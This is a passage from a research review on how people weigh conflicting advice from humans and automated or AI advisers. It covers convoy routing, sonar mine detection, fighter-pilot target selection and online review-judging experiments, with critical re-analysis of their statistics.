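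Both effects were statistically significant but small. Perceived risk accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust in the officer, and workload for about 5% of the variation in trust in the map. How trusting a student was in general was a much stronger predictor, with a β of .50 for trust in the officer and .34 for trust in the map, so a high score for the officer often reflected only the student's general level of trust.

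More students followed the officer than the map, as Pearson and colleagues had expected, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 126 decisions, this result is weak evidence that the students had no preference. If every student had taken one of the two recommended routes, the split would have needed to be about 75 to 51 to be significant at the usual threshold. If students in general preferred the officer by 55% to 45%, an experiment this size would produce a significant result only about one time in five.

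*In Automation We Trust?*, a second report by Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn on what appear to be the same 126 students, includes perceived risk, workload and general trust together in both regressions. The new coefficients, .23 for risk and −.25 for workload, are almost the same as before. This shows that the results do not depend on the exact choice of factors, but it does not independently confirm them.

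They also divided trust in the officer into three parts, following a model from management research in which people trust someone they consider able, well-meaning and honest. Students who perceived more risk rated him higher on all three. Danger on a map does not seem like evidence of a stranger's honesty, so the students may have been expressing general warmth towards him rather than a considered view of his competence.

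The workload result is more surprising, because earlier research with a single machine had found that people relied on automation more when they were busy. Pearson and colleagues suggest that working out whether to trust the map was itself a burden, which could have outweighed the benefit of using it. This is plausible because the officer simply told the students which way to go, while they had to interpret the map, which takes a busy person more effort than using an aid that announces an answer.

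However, the workload questionnaire did not work well. Its questions are supposed to measure the same thing, so people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Cronbach's alpha, a common index of this consistency, was only .49, against .87 or more for the trust questionnaires. Pearson and colleagues think this was partly due to the question about physical effort, since the students used only a mouse and keyboard.

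### A mistake in the table of averages

Pearson and colleagues published summary statistics that do not fit the scales they describe. They report a mean of 47.8 for perceived risk, which students rated with a single question on a five-point scale. The mean of 4.5 for general trust is possible on that questionnaire's seven-point scale, but the standard deviation of 9.30 is not.

The two means were almost certainly swapped. *Leading the Convoy*, which compares the same number of students with a group of soldiers, gives the students' mean perceived risk as 4.52, with the same standard deviation of 1.79. The trust scores make sense only as totals, although Pearson and colleagues describe them as averages.

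| Measure | Printed mean | Printed standard deviation | Probable mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk, one question | 47.8 | 1.79 | 4.5 |
| General trust, 10 questions scored 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 9.30 | 47.8 (total) |
| Trust in the map, 11 questions scored 1 to 5 | 31.1 | 5.48 | 31.1 (total) |
| Trust in the officer, 19 questions scored 1 to 5 | 67.4 | 9.38 | 67.4 (total) |
| Workload | 3.1 | 1.07 | 3.1 |

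Even the corrected figure for risk does not fit a five-point scale. If the average were 4.52 out of 5, the standard deviation could not be much above 1.3, so the question probably had more than five possible answers. The second report repeats the same five pairs of numbers, but most have different labels.

The mistake probably did not affect the main results. The regression coefficients agree with the corrected figures, which suggests that someone made the error when preparing the table and that the data were correct. With the correction, students gave the officer about 3.5 out of 5 per question and the map about 2.8. That does not show that they trusted him more, because the questions about each were different.

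### Why the two results can both be true

Lyons and Stokes compared how each person behaved at different levels of danger. Pearson and colleagues showed everyone the same danger and asked how it felt, which allowed them to compare different people. The two comparisons can give opposite results. For example, a nervous student may trust the officer more than a calm student does, even though both would turn to the map if it showed more bombs.

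The students' choices may also have influenced their feelings. They rated the risk after picking a route, and the map's route was by design the one with the fewest bomb sites. Students who followed the officer had therefore just sent the convoy past more bomb sites, so they had good reason to see the situation as risky and also a motive to think well of the officer. Perceived risk and trust in the officer would then rise together even if fear had no effect on trust. Pearson and colleagues could have ruled this out by asking about risk before the students chose.

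Another difference is that Lyons and Stokes found their effect in people's choices, while Pearson and colleagues found theirs in trust. Pearson and colleagues think this is a likely reason for the disagreement.

More recent evidence supports the general point. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people's ratings of their advisers mostly matched how much they relied on them. When the two differed, the ratings usually tracked the quality of the advice more closely. Without feedback, people did not rely any more on good advisers than on bad ones, but their ratings still partly distinguished between them. Apparently, people can notice that an adviser is poor and still follow its advice.

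Pearson and colleagues also question whether the officer's recommendations in the earlier experiment were consistent across scenarios. Each participant met him repeatedly, so an unconvincing performance in one scenario could have reduced reliance on him in another. If he happened to be less persuasive when the risk was high, the result would reflect his performance rather than a preference for machines. The students in the later experiment saw him only once, so they could not be affected in this way. Pearson and colleagues add that 40 participants is a small sample, although comparing each participant with themselves across scenarios partly makes up for that.

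Neither experiment settles whether the order of advice matters, which is one of the main questions left by Überlingen and the near-collision in Japan. Pearson and colleagues randomly assigned students to see the map first, the officer first or both together, but neither of their 2016 reports compares the three groups.

### Soldiers and the third route

The result can also depend on who takes part. *Leading the Convoy* compares the 126 students with 29 members of US special operations forces, whose average age was 38. A significantly larger share of the soldiers than of the students chose the route that neither adviser favoured. The students followed the map and the officer each somewhat more often, but neither difference was significant.

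The soldiers also rated the risk lower than the students did, at 3.14 on average against 4.52, and their workload lower, at 32 against 46. They may have had reasons for taking the third route that a student wouldn't think of, such as a suspicion that the enemy would expect a convoy on the safest-looking road. Or they may have been more confident in their own judgement, whether or not it was better. We can't tell which from their choices, because the researchers recorded where people sent the convoy but not whether it would have arrived.

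The comparison is limited because there were only 29 soldiers, and they were older as well as more experienced. The chi-square statistic for the overall test also looks like a misprint. This statistic measures how far the two groups' choices differ, and the reported value of .028 would mean that the groups chose almost identically. The figure is probably the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance, which would fit the other results.

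The students' choices may not show what trained staff would do, and experienced people may not settle a conflict by siding with one of the advisers. Marchand and colleagues later built on the convoy task in their study of military pilots.

### Describing an adviser as an expert

In the experiments so far, participants knew little about how good either adviser was. Pearson, Geden and Mayhorn (2019), in *Who's the real expert here?*, used a similar convoy task to test the effect of pedigree, by describing the human and the machine as more or less expert. An earlier conference presentation of this work reported that 200 people each made eight route decisions, two of them with conflicting advice, and that each adviser had either high or low pedigree.

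Participants generally trusted the human more, even when the machine seemed similar to an expert. They trusted the machine more only when its pedigree was far greater than the human's.

Preferring the human does no harm when the two advisers are equally good, but it does when the machine is somewhat better. To find out how often people follow the human in that case, researchers would need to test several levels of pedigree and see how large the machine's advantage must be before people switch to its advice. They would also need a known right answer. Comparing high with low pedigree shows only that some gap is large enough to make people switch.

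In 2019, Pearson and colleagues also found that a person's trust strongly predicted which adviser that person followed. This is compatible with their 2016 result, which came from comparing the number of students who followed each adviser. If half of a group trusts the officer more and follows him, and the other half trusts the map more and follows it, the totals will be equal even though trust predicts every choice.

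The 2019 result is therefore a reason not to dismiss trust questionnaires altogether, since they may be a fairly good guide when researchers ask about both advisers and compare the answers. The result does not prove that trust caused the choices, because people also tend to think well of advice they have taken.

The preference for the human may not extend to current AI systems. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants rated advisers based on large language models as more persuasive, likeable and reliable than human advisers. A chatbot can argue for its recommendation in fluent prose, so it has more opportunity to seem likeable than the map marked with bomb sites used in the convoy experiments.

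Pearson and colleagues warn designers to be careful about presenting automation as expert when people will also have human advisers. Their example is a conflict between an air traffic controller and an onboard system. The warning makes most sense for new equipment, which users can judge only by its description. After working with it for a while, they can also judge it by its results. Madhavan (2005), in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, described advisers in a luggage-screening task as novices or experts, and found that the advantage of an "expert" machine broke down once it made errors.

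Researchers cannot learn from descriptions alone how that change happens or how long it takes. They need to give participants repeated advice from both sources, as in the X-ray task that Merritt and colleagues used. An experienced operator may have seen an impressive system fail several times, or an unimpressive one succeed, so a sentence about a system's expertise will probably matter less to her than to a student who is new to it.

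Experience does not always provide a useful record of an adviser's accuracy, however. An officer who sends a convoy along one route never learns what would have happened on the other two. If the convoy arrives safely, the adviser he ignored may have been right as well. A pilot may have no record of the particular controller on the radio and have to judge him by his role. In such work, an adviser's reputation could keep influencing people for years because little happens that would correct it.

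## Repeated advice in X-ray screening and mine detection

A security officer who screens hundreds of bags with the same colleague and computer can learn how often each is right, unlike a student who makes a single decision about a convoy. She may also judge one adviser by comparison with the other. A run of mistakes by the computer might make the colleague look better or make her suspicious of both.

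Learning which adviser is better can take many decisions. On a yes/no question, cases where the two agree don't help, because both are right or both are wrong. If the officer's advisers are like the investor's, they are right 80% and 70% of the time and their errors are independent. Even if she always finds out the correct answer, she then needs about 23 conflicts, or about 60 decisions, to have a 90% chance that the better adviser has been right more often.

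Without feedback, she can only compare each adviser with her own opinion. If she is right 70% of the time, and her errors are also independent of theirs, she will agree with the better adviser in 62% of cases and with the worse one in 58%, a difference that is hard to notice. If her colleague tends to make the same mistakes she does, she will agree with him more often and may conclude that he is the better adviser.

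### X-ray screening

In Merritt and colleagues' X-ray task, participants received simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. They rejected much of the advice from both.

A likely reason is that when two advisers disagree on a yes/no question, one of them always agrees with a participant who has her own opinion. Her view then has a two-to-one majority, so if she decides by counting votes, the conflict will never change her mind.

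Keeping her own answer may also be the best choice. If the two advisers are equally reliable, their contradictory recommendations cancel out, leaving only her own view. But if both advisers disagree with her, and all three are right 70% of the time with independent errors, the advisers will be right in 70% of those cases and she should switch. Whether the participants were wrong to reject so much advice therefore depends on how often they rejected it when both advisers agreed.

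Among participants who relied on the advice, those who liked the machine more than the human shifted towards the machine during the first half of the task. In the later part, neither relative liking nor relative trust was significantly related to reliance. Earlier research with a single aid had found that trust was associated with reliance throughout.

People may go by their first impressions until they have seen enough of each adviser's work. Or they may have settled into a routine, so that their behaviour changed too little for their attitudes to explain much. The later result is only a null finding, from a sample reduced by leaving out people who did not use the advice. The abstract gives the direction of the liking effect but not its size, so it only weakly supports any claim about how much liking matters.

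According to Marchand and colleagues, participants in this experiment favoured the machine at first and moved towards the human as they gained experience. This average trend and the result about liking can both be true, because the latter concerns differences between participants. A person who liked the machine could have moved towards it while most others moved away.

### False alarms and misses

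A detection aid can give a false alarm, reporting a target that is not there, or it can miss a real target. Designers can reduce misses by making the aid respond to weaker evidence, but it will then give more false alarms. They usually accept this for naval mines because missing one is so dangerous. However, operators who get too many false alarms may start to ignore correct alarms too.

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this with a single adviser. They asked 70 people to look for mines in sonar images of the seabed, half of which contained a mine. Each person worked with an automated aid at two settings. The aid was right about 83% of the time at both, but the mix of errors differed, so an alarm was more likely to be correct at one setting than at the other.

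| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 50 images without a mine | 6 | 12 |
| Misses in 50 images with a mine | 11 | 5 |
| Chance that an alarm is correct | 87% | 79% |
| Chance that no alarm is correct | 80% | 88% |

People's trust in the aid did not differ significantly between the settings. Participants told the false-alarm rate trusted the aid more than those who had to work it out. The uninformed participants also tended to copy the aid, reporting mines more readily when it gave more alarms, although the share of images with mines had not changed.

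The aid did not make people more accurate. After some practice, they were right 84% of the time on their own, compared with 81% and 82% with the aid. They were also more confident in their own ability when working alone later in the session than when using the aid with more false alarms.

A 2023 experiment added a human adviser to this kind of task. Fifty students each judged 340 sonar images with advice from a machine and a "co-commander", who was a member of the research team posing as another participant. He and the student drew roles from a hat, but the draw was rigged so that the student was always the lead commander. The co-commander then went into the next room, supposedly to enter his recommendations, but the researchers had already programmed them. For each image, the student gave a first impression, saw both recommendations and then gave a final answer.

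The machine was wrong on 30.6% of images for all the students. For half of them, it gave false alarms on 25% of all images and missed mines on 5.6%, and for the other half these figures were reversed. The co-commander was wrong on 27% of images, with equal numbers of false alarms and misses. The students received no feedback after the training.

The researchers expected trust in the machine to fall faster among students who got more false alarms. Trust fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. With 25 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference. However, Knocton and colleagues had also found no difference in a larger sample where each person tried both settings, so the result does not seem specific to having two advisers. The students had heard how the machine compared objects with known features of mines, which may have made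 its false alarms seem excusable.

Students whose machine gave few false alarms but missed many mines trusted the human co-commander more than the other students did. He may have looked like the better adviser when he marked an object the machine had passed over, even if the student did not blame the machine.

This result is fragile. Its p-value was .049, just under the usual threshold of .05, and the comparison included ratings the students gave before receiving any real advice. If the machine's errors were responsible, the gap between the groups should have grown during the session, but the test for that growth was not significant.

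The evidence on self-confidence is stronger. Self-confidence rose steadily among students whose machine missed many mines and did not change significantly among the others, and the difference between the groups was significant. Students probably felt they were doing well when they thought they had spotted a mine that the machine had missed. Nobody told them the right answers, so they may have been wrong about some of those mines.

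A general trust score may also be a poor way to detect the effect of false alarms. Suppose half the images contained a mine, the two advisers' errors were independent, and only the presence of a mine mattered, not its position. The machine with many false alarms would be right about 40% of the time when it reported a mine and the co-commander did not, and about 62% of the time when the co-commander reported a mine and the machine did not. For the machine with many misses, the two figures would be reversed.

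Both machines would be right in about 46% of all conflicts. A sensible student could therefore trust the two machines equally but still need to follow them in opposite kinds of conflict. Only the students' choices could show whether they did this, and the researchers left those for a separate publication.

### A poor adviser beside a good one

In the 2023 experiment, the machine and the human were about equally reliable. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, studied what happens when one adviser is clearly worse than the other. In her main experiment, most of the 329 participants watched two video feeds from robots searching an office building and had an adviser for each feed. They judged whether each room contained a terrorist, an unconscious civilian or a bomb, or was empty.

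Each adviser was right either 75% or 95% of the time. In an earlier experiment with one feed, people working alone had been right about 82% of the time, so the poor adviser was less accurate than an unaided person and the good one more accurate. Participants had two good advisers, two poor ones or one of each.

Ross told some participants that their advisers were two students who had already done the task, and showed a face for each. Others had two robots, of either the same type or different types. No participant had one human and one robot adviser. The two advisers also handled different feeds, so they never gave conflicting answers to the same question. The experiment can therefore show whether one adviser's record affects how people treat another, but not how people settle a conflict between them.

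The study found that the quality of one adviser had some effect on how participants treated the other. On a nine-point scale, participants rated their trust in the poor adviser at 6.0 on average when it was paired with a good adviser and 5.6 when it was paired with another poor one, but they did not follow it any more often in the first case. Pairing a good adviser with a poor one did not significantly reduce trust in the good adviser, but participants agreed with it 83% of the time, compared with 85% when both advisers were good.

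These effects are small. A difference of two percentage points over 60 trials is about one decision. The increase in trust was significant only by a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the direction the researcher predicted.

Ross measured reliance by how often a participant's answer matched the adviser's, but this also depends on how accurate the participant and adviser are. A participant who ignored both advisers and was right 82% of the time would match the good adviser in about 78% of cases and the poor one in 63%, if the participant's errors were independent of the advisers'. The spillover comparison avoids this problem because it is between advisers of the same reliability.

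The trust ratings suggested that spillover was greatest between human advisers, although Ross had expected it to be least there because two people are more independent than two robots running similar programs. The poor human adviser gained the most trust from a good companion, with an average rating of 6.3 compared with 5.4. A good robot lost trust beside a poor robot of a different type, with 6.6 compared with 7.3. Robots of the same type showed no significant spillover in either direction, which does not fit well with the idea that people form a single level of trust in a whole system.

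This ranking is uncertain because each group had only about 33 people. Each effect could plausibly be half a standard deviation larger or smaller. Some participants also doubted the human advisers, whose strikingly similar faces Ross had made by blending many photographs.

Experience may also change how a person's general level of trust affects her view of an adviser. In the convoy task, students who were more trusting in general trusted the officer more. Ross found no such relationship before people had worked with their advisers. After working with two poor advisers, the more trusting people trusted them slightly less than others did (r = −.20). This could easily be a chance result, because Ross tested many such correlations and the questionnaire had low internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha = .52).

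After an obvious error, participants were less likely to accept the adviser's next recommendation, which was always correct, if the adviser was supposedly a human rather than a robot. Ross had predicted the reverse, because earlier research suggested that people expect machines to be perfect and so judge their errors more harshly. She thinks people may have seen a simple mistake by a person as carelessness and the same mistake by a robot as a glitch.

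The effect was small, accounting for about 5% of the variation. Because of a programming fault, Ross could analyse it only for the poor advisers. When an error was hard to spot, people did not treat humans and robots significantly differently, perhaps because many had not noticed the error.

The kind of error made a much bigger difference. Participants agreed with an adviser's next recommendation 80% of the time after a false alarm and 95% after a miss. But in the sonar experiments, the false-alarm rate had no significant effect on trust in the machine. A false alarm might make people wary for the next case without changing their overall opinion of the adviser. If so, people could follow a human adviser over a machine that has just given a false alarm, even when the machine has the better long-run record.

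## Military pilots choosing between a ground controller and an AI drone

The convoy and sonar experiments relied mostly on students. Lyons and Stokes found that people turned to the map as danger rose, while Pearson and colleagues found no clear preference. Marchand and colleagues thought that age and experience could explain the difference. Lyons and Stokes had recruited at an air base, and their participants were 36 on average, while Pearson and colleagues' students were 19 on average.

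Marchand and colleagues therefore predicted that older, more experienced people would prefer an AI adviser to a human one, and that younger people would have no preference. They tested 37 student pilots and 37 operational fighter aircrew. The aircrew preferred the human adviser.

### Two images and five seconds

Each participant imagined flying a close air support mission, an attack on enemy targets near friendly troops. The two advisers were a joint terminal attack controller (a soldier who guides aircraft from the ground) and an autonomous drone with AI. Each adviser supplied an aerial image of a possible target, and the participant had five seconds to click on one of the two images.

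The two images always showed different places that fitted the description of the target, such as two different bridges. The researchers had matched each pair so that people were equally likely to pick either image, so studying the pictures was little help. Participants had to rely on who had sent each image and on the sender's reliability, which was shown as a number and on a gauge.

Each adviser's figure was 20, 50, 70 or 90%, giving 16 combinations. Each participant saw every combination four times and so made 64 decisions.

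Unlike in Convoy Leader, both advisers gave the same kind of recommendation, and participants had little opinion of their own. But neither image was correct, so the results show whom people followed, not whether they chose well.

Participants also had to pick one of the two images, while a real pilot could hold fire or ask the controller to describe the target again. If two advisers are each right only 20% of the time, err independently and never choose the same wrong place, both are wrong in about two-thirds of their conflicts.

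### How often people followed the higher figure

The simplest sensible rule is to follow whichever adviser has the higher figure.

| Higher stated reliability | Decisions per person | Students choosing the human | Aircrew choosing the human | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 24 | 76% | 89% | 100% |
| AI | 24 | 37% | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 16 | 60% | 71% | Either |

Both groups mostly followed the rule, but they broke it more often when it favoured the AI. Over the 48 decisions with unequal figures, students broke it about 15 times each on average, and aircrew members about nine times.

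If the figures had been true, and again assuming independent errors and no shared wrong answers, we estimate that people following the rule would have found the target in about 68% of the decisions with unequal figures. The aircrew would have found it in about 62% when the human was the better adviser, but only 52% when the AI was. The students would have found it in about 54% and 47%, respectively. These estimates assume that people broke the rule equally often for every combination. They probably overstate the loss of accuracy when the AI was better, because people broke the rule more often when the AI's lead was small and the choice mattered less.

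The students also differed widely from one another. When the AI had the higher reliability figure, the standard deviation in how often each student chose the human was about 38 percentage points, judging by the published t-test. It would have been about 10 if every student had had a 37% chance of choosing the human each time, so some students must have followed the controller in most of these decisions and others in hardly any. The aircrew differed much less, at least when the human was more reliable. Marchand and colleagues suggest that squadron training had standardised their behaviour.

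### Why the human had an advantage

When the two figures were equal, the aircrew clearly preferred the human (p < .001), while the students' preference for the human was not quite significant (p = .07). Whether both advisers were at 20% or both at 90% made no significant difference. If the figures are true, either image is equally likely to be right, so breaking the tie in the human's favour does not lower the chance of choosing correctly.

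The preference for the human is harder to defend when the AI has the higher figure. Marchand and colleagues found that people followed the better adviser significantly more often when it was the human (p = .002). Their test treats each person's two scores as if they came from different people, although someone who always picks the human will score 100% when the human is better and 0% when the AI is. Even if the two scores were as negatively correlated as possible, the published averages and t-tests imply a p-value of about .03, so the difference is probably real.

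The size of the lead mattered only when the AI was ahead. People chose the human about as often with a 20-point lead as with a 70-point lead, but they chose the AI significantly less often when it led by 20 points than when it led by more. This resembles Pearson and colleagues' 2019 result on pedigree, where the machine also needed a large advantage.

One possible explanation is that people did not fully believe the AI's figure. A pilot who assumes that the drone is 20 points less reliable than its gauge shows will prefer the human when the figures are equal or the human's is higher, treat a small AI lead as a tie, and still follow the AI when its lead is large. This is roughly the pattern in the data. Discounting the AI's figure would not be irrational, since a drone that does well in tests may do worse against an enemy trying to deceive it. *Collaboration humain*, a doctoral project proposal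 from ONERA, the French aerospace research centre where Maille works, warns that cyberattacks will make it harder for pilots to judge the reliability of their sources. But people would make exactly the same choices if they believed the figure and simply preferred the human by the equivalent of 20 points.

The controller's role may matter too. In real operations, a ground controller normally has to clear an attack before the aircraft releases a weapon. Pilots used to that rule may hesitate to strike a place the controller did not indicate, whatever the gauge shows, and may expect the controller to know where friendly troops are. Marchand and colleagues asked participants only to choose the image they thought showed the target, but experienced aircrew may have brought these habits to the task.

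Marchand and colleagues suggest that the danger of the mission made people wary of the AI, but they kept the level of risk constant, so they could not test this. Some support comes from a study of military AI advice whose abstract Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*. The study found strong aversion to algorithms, especially when an attack threatened high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

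The machine being an AI probably made little difference. Chaudron, Burkhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Trust*, used an earlier version of the task in which the second adviser was a map program similar to Google Earth. Their 40 participants were students at the French Air Force Academy, about the same age as the student pilots. The published statistics imply that they chose the human in about 61% of all decisions, compared with 57% for the student pilots who had the AI drone. However, Maille, Amokrane-ferka and colleagues (2024), in *Expérimentation de la confiance d’un utilisateur de système d’IA*, mention a later experiment by Munoz in which people responded differently to conventional automation and to AI.

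Chaudron and colleagues also asked participants how strongly they believed that machines perform almost perfectly. They reported that participants with stronger beliefs chose the map program more often. The effect was tiny, and its statistical significance came from treating some 2,550 decisions as if each had been made by a different person. The study had only 40 participants, so this is weak evidence that such beliefs explain whose advice people follow.

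### What a stated figure can and cannot test

Stating each adviser's reliability lets researchers set its apparent quality exactly and study trust before people have worked with either one. But the figures were unlike anything a pilot would learn about a colleague. The controller's stated reliability could be 90% in one decision and 20% in the next, and nobody found out whether an image had been right.

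The reliability figures also stood out because there was so little else on the screen. People may pay less attention to them while flying, talking on the radio and watching for missiles, so the experiment may overstate how well people would follow the better adviser in practice.

Working with an unreliable AI can have a lasting effect on trust that a changing reliability figure does not. In Maille and colleagues' own experiment, 32 people sorted noisy images of the letter O and the digit 0 with help from an AI, without being told how reliable it was. They trusted it less and spent longer checking it when it made errors in 10 to 30% of cases than when it made none. Those who had started with the error-prone AI then trusted a perfect one less than people who had worked with a perfect one throughout. The reverse effect, lingering trust in an AI that had become error-prone, was not significant.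 Each of these comparisons involved only 16 people, but they suggest that a drone that performed badly in its first month might need more than a new figure on its gauge to regain a squadron's trust.

### Whether experience made the difference

Marchand and colleagues write in their abstract that the preference for the human at equal reliability was greater among the experts, but the direct comparison does not establish this. The aircrew chose the human 11 percentage points more often than the students did (p = .08), with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 23 points. Only the aircrew's preference was statistically significant, but the students' only just missed the threshold, so this is not good evidence that the groups differ.

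The aircrew also seem to have paid more attention to the reliability figures than the students did. When the figures were unequal, the aircrew chose the human in 89% of decisions if the human was more reliable and in 28% if the AI was, a drop of 61 points. The students' share dropped by only 39 points. Both groups favoured the human to a similar degree. Across these two conditions, the students chose the human in about 57% of decisions and the aircrew in about 59%, compared with 50% for someone who favoured neither adviser.

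Marchand and colleagues found that the aircrew followed the more reliable adviser significantly more often (p = .03). This result is also uncertain, because it comes from the same analysis that treats each person's two scores as unrelated, and it might not remain significant after a correction. When they analysed the two conditions separately, the groups differed significantly if the human was more reliable (p = .03) but not if the AI was (p = .25).

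Even a clear difference between the students and the aircrew would be hard to attribute to expertise. The students were aged 20 to 28 and the aircrew 29 to 46. The aircrew had flown real close air support missions, while the students knew them only in theory. The groups therefore differed in age, flying experience and familiarity with real controllers all at once. A comparison of young aircrew who have worked with controllers and older pilots who have not would help separate these factors. All 74 participants were men.

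The paper's key points describe the experienced group as people who had encountered automated aids before 2000, but that cannot be a good description of most of them. Their average age was 38 in a study published in 2024, so a typical member was a teenager in 2000 and the youngest were small children.

### Automation bias with one adviser

Marchand and colleagues conclude that automation bias was absent and that researchers should reconsider earlier findings about it. The first conclusion depends on their broader definition of automation bias, under which neither group was biased towards the AI overall. But some people did follow the machine when they had better advice. When the controller had the higher figure, students chose the drone's image in 24% of decisions and aircrew in 11%. It was more common for people to follow the controller when the drone's advice was better.

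The experiment could not have revealed automation bias in the usual sense, because the two images were equally plausible and the pilots had almost nothing to check. On a mission with no controller, even a pilot who always chose the controller's image over the drone's could attack the drone's target without checking it.

Studies with one adviser still find such behaviour. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), six of eight pilots whose AI system recommended an airport chose it without considering the traffic there, compared with one of eight pilots without AI. According to UC Merced's *Study*, a university news article, people choosing targets for simulated drone strikes were right about 70% of the time at first, but only about 50% after hearing a robot's unreliable advice. The researchers had shown participants pictures of civilian victims, and the participants appear to have taken the task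 seriously. High stakes are therefore not enough to stop people from following a machine's bad advice when nobody contradicts it.

In the closest comparable military study, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. They did so almost twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively as when testing was still in progress, but about equally often for the AI and the human. Like the French pilots, the cadets responded to signs of reliability, but unlike the pilots, they showed no clear preference for the human. This may be because they never had to reject one adviser to follow the other, though the two studies also differ in task and nationality.

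Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed and the public in 9.0%. The cadets had also done much better during practice, with 77% correct against 52%, but the difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is doubtful because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to include many in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer.

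### Work since 2024

Marchand's group has continued to study aircrew and AI drones, but its newest experiment has no human adviser. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026), 40 military aircrew flew a low-altitude route in virtual reality. Every 90 seconds they received a target proposal attributed to a drone and had up to ten seconds to judge whether it described the target's position correctly.

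At first, the participants were wrong about half the time, no better than guessing. A day later, those who had trained for 45 minutes were wrong in 25% of cases, and the others in 43%. If untrained aircrew cannot check one proposal in ten seconds while flying, they are unlikely to be able to compare two proposals in five seconds. Until training made checking fast enough to be useful, they would have to choose based on the source of the advice, much as participants in the 2024 experiment did.

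ONERA advertised a doctoral project for autumn 2025 on how trust in AI systems develops over repeated interactions. According to the proposal, this is less well tested than how trust first forms. Aircrew who fly with the same drones for months will be able to judge them by their record as well as by a figure on a gauge.

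## Second opinions from a person or an AI

The French pilots knew the stated reliability of both the controller and the drone. People who want a second opinion on an investment or a diagnosis usually have no such figures, and the person they ask may be anyone from a specialist to a stranger on the internet. Experiments on such decisions have produced conflicting results on whether people favour the human adviser. This seems to be partly because the human was an expert in some experiments and an anonymous stranger in others.

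### Expert forecasts and statistical forecasts

*The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods* (Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reports two studies of stock-price forecasting. Participants made a forecast, saw advice and could then adjust their forecast. In the first study, two groups saw the same advice, but one believed it came from a human expert and the other believed it came from a statistical method. The second group gave it much less weight.

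In the second study, each participant received two forecasts. When both supposedly came from experts, or both from statistical methods, the label made little difference to how much people adjusted. When one forecast supposedly came from an expert and the other from a statistical method, people gave the expert's much more weight.

With two advisers, the preference appeared only when one was human and the other statistical. A researcher who had tested only the matching pairs would have concluded that people with two advisers don't care which kind they get. It's less clear why the label also mattered in the first study, where nobody could compare an expert with a statistical method. Perhaps two statistical forecasts seemed more credible than one.

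The conflict in these studies was milder than the pilots' because people can compromise between two numerical forecasts. If an expert predicts that a share will reach $110 and a statistical model predicts $100, an investor can settle on $107 without rejecting either adviser. If she could only buy or not buy, the same preference for the expert might lead her to side with the expert every time. A moderate difference in the weight people give each adviser can therefore become a large difference in their choices.

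In *Paging Dr. JARVIS!*, Larkin, Drummond and Árvai studied more serious decisions, but showed each participant only one adviser. They asked 517 Americans to imagine having a tumour that might spread, and to choose between immediate surgery and waiting a year. Another 508 imagined owning shares mostly in oil and gas companies, and chose between moving their money towards renewable energy now and waiting. Participants said how confident they were, read a recommendation from either a human expert or an AI, and decided again.

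People who heard from a doctor moved on average about 44% of the way from their first answer to full agreement with the recommendation, while those who heard from a medical AI moved about 18%. In the financial scenario, the figures were 29% for a human adviser and 20% for an AI.

The AI had about the same influence in both scenarios, but the doctor had much more influence than the financial adviser. Participants also said they trusted medical professionals more than financial ones (5.40 versus 4.42 on a seven-point scale). The apparent aversion to machines in medicine may therefore be mostly respect for doctors.

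The decisions were imaginary, and about a fifth of the participants moved away from the advice they received. Larkin and colleagues counted them as not having moved, because they couldn't tell whether these people disliked the advice or had stopped paying attention.

They also point out that Logg and colleagues found the opposite preference in 2019, with people more receptive to an algorithm's advice than to a person's. The human advice in that research came from other participants, not experts.

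### A stranger's opinion beside an AI's

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested what happens when the second opinion comes from a stranger. They paid online workers to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model also judged every review and got 15 right.

In the first experiment, with 428 people, one group saw only the AI's answers, while three other groups also saw a peer's answer on every review. The peers were online workers who had judged the same reviews earlier without seeing the AI's answers, so the opposing advice did come from a person and a machine. From 34 such workers, the researchers picked three who agreed with the AI most often, three who agreed about half the time and three who agreed least.

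These peers also differed in how good they were, as we can work out from the published agreement rates.

| | Peers who agreed most | Peers who agreed half the time | Peers who agreed least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 77% | 50% | 30% |
| Were right | 72% | 52% | 42% |
| AI was right when they conflicted | 57% | 73% | 74% |

The peers who agreed least were less accurate than chance. The AI was right in most of the conflicts in all three groups, so a participant with no view of her own should have followed it.

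Participants who saw a peer's answers followed the AI less. With the peers who agreed most, over-reliance on the AI fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. Both changes were larger with the peers who agreed least. Accuracy did not change significantly in any group.

The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the reviews, so the 12-point gain there adds about 3 points to overall accuracy, while the 6-point loss on the other three-quarters takes away about 4.6. If both effects stayed the same size, second opinions from these peers would improve accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time. Lu and colleagues likewise warn that always showing a second opinion is more likely to do harm when the AI is more accurate.

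To separate agreement from conflict, they used a regression that allows for differences between people and between reviews. For the peers who agreed with the AI most often, the regression coefficients imply these figures for a typical participant and review.

| What the participant saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's answer | 87% | 79% |
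| A peer who agreed with the AI | 83% | 71% |
| A peer who contradicted the AI | 67% | 55% |

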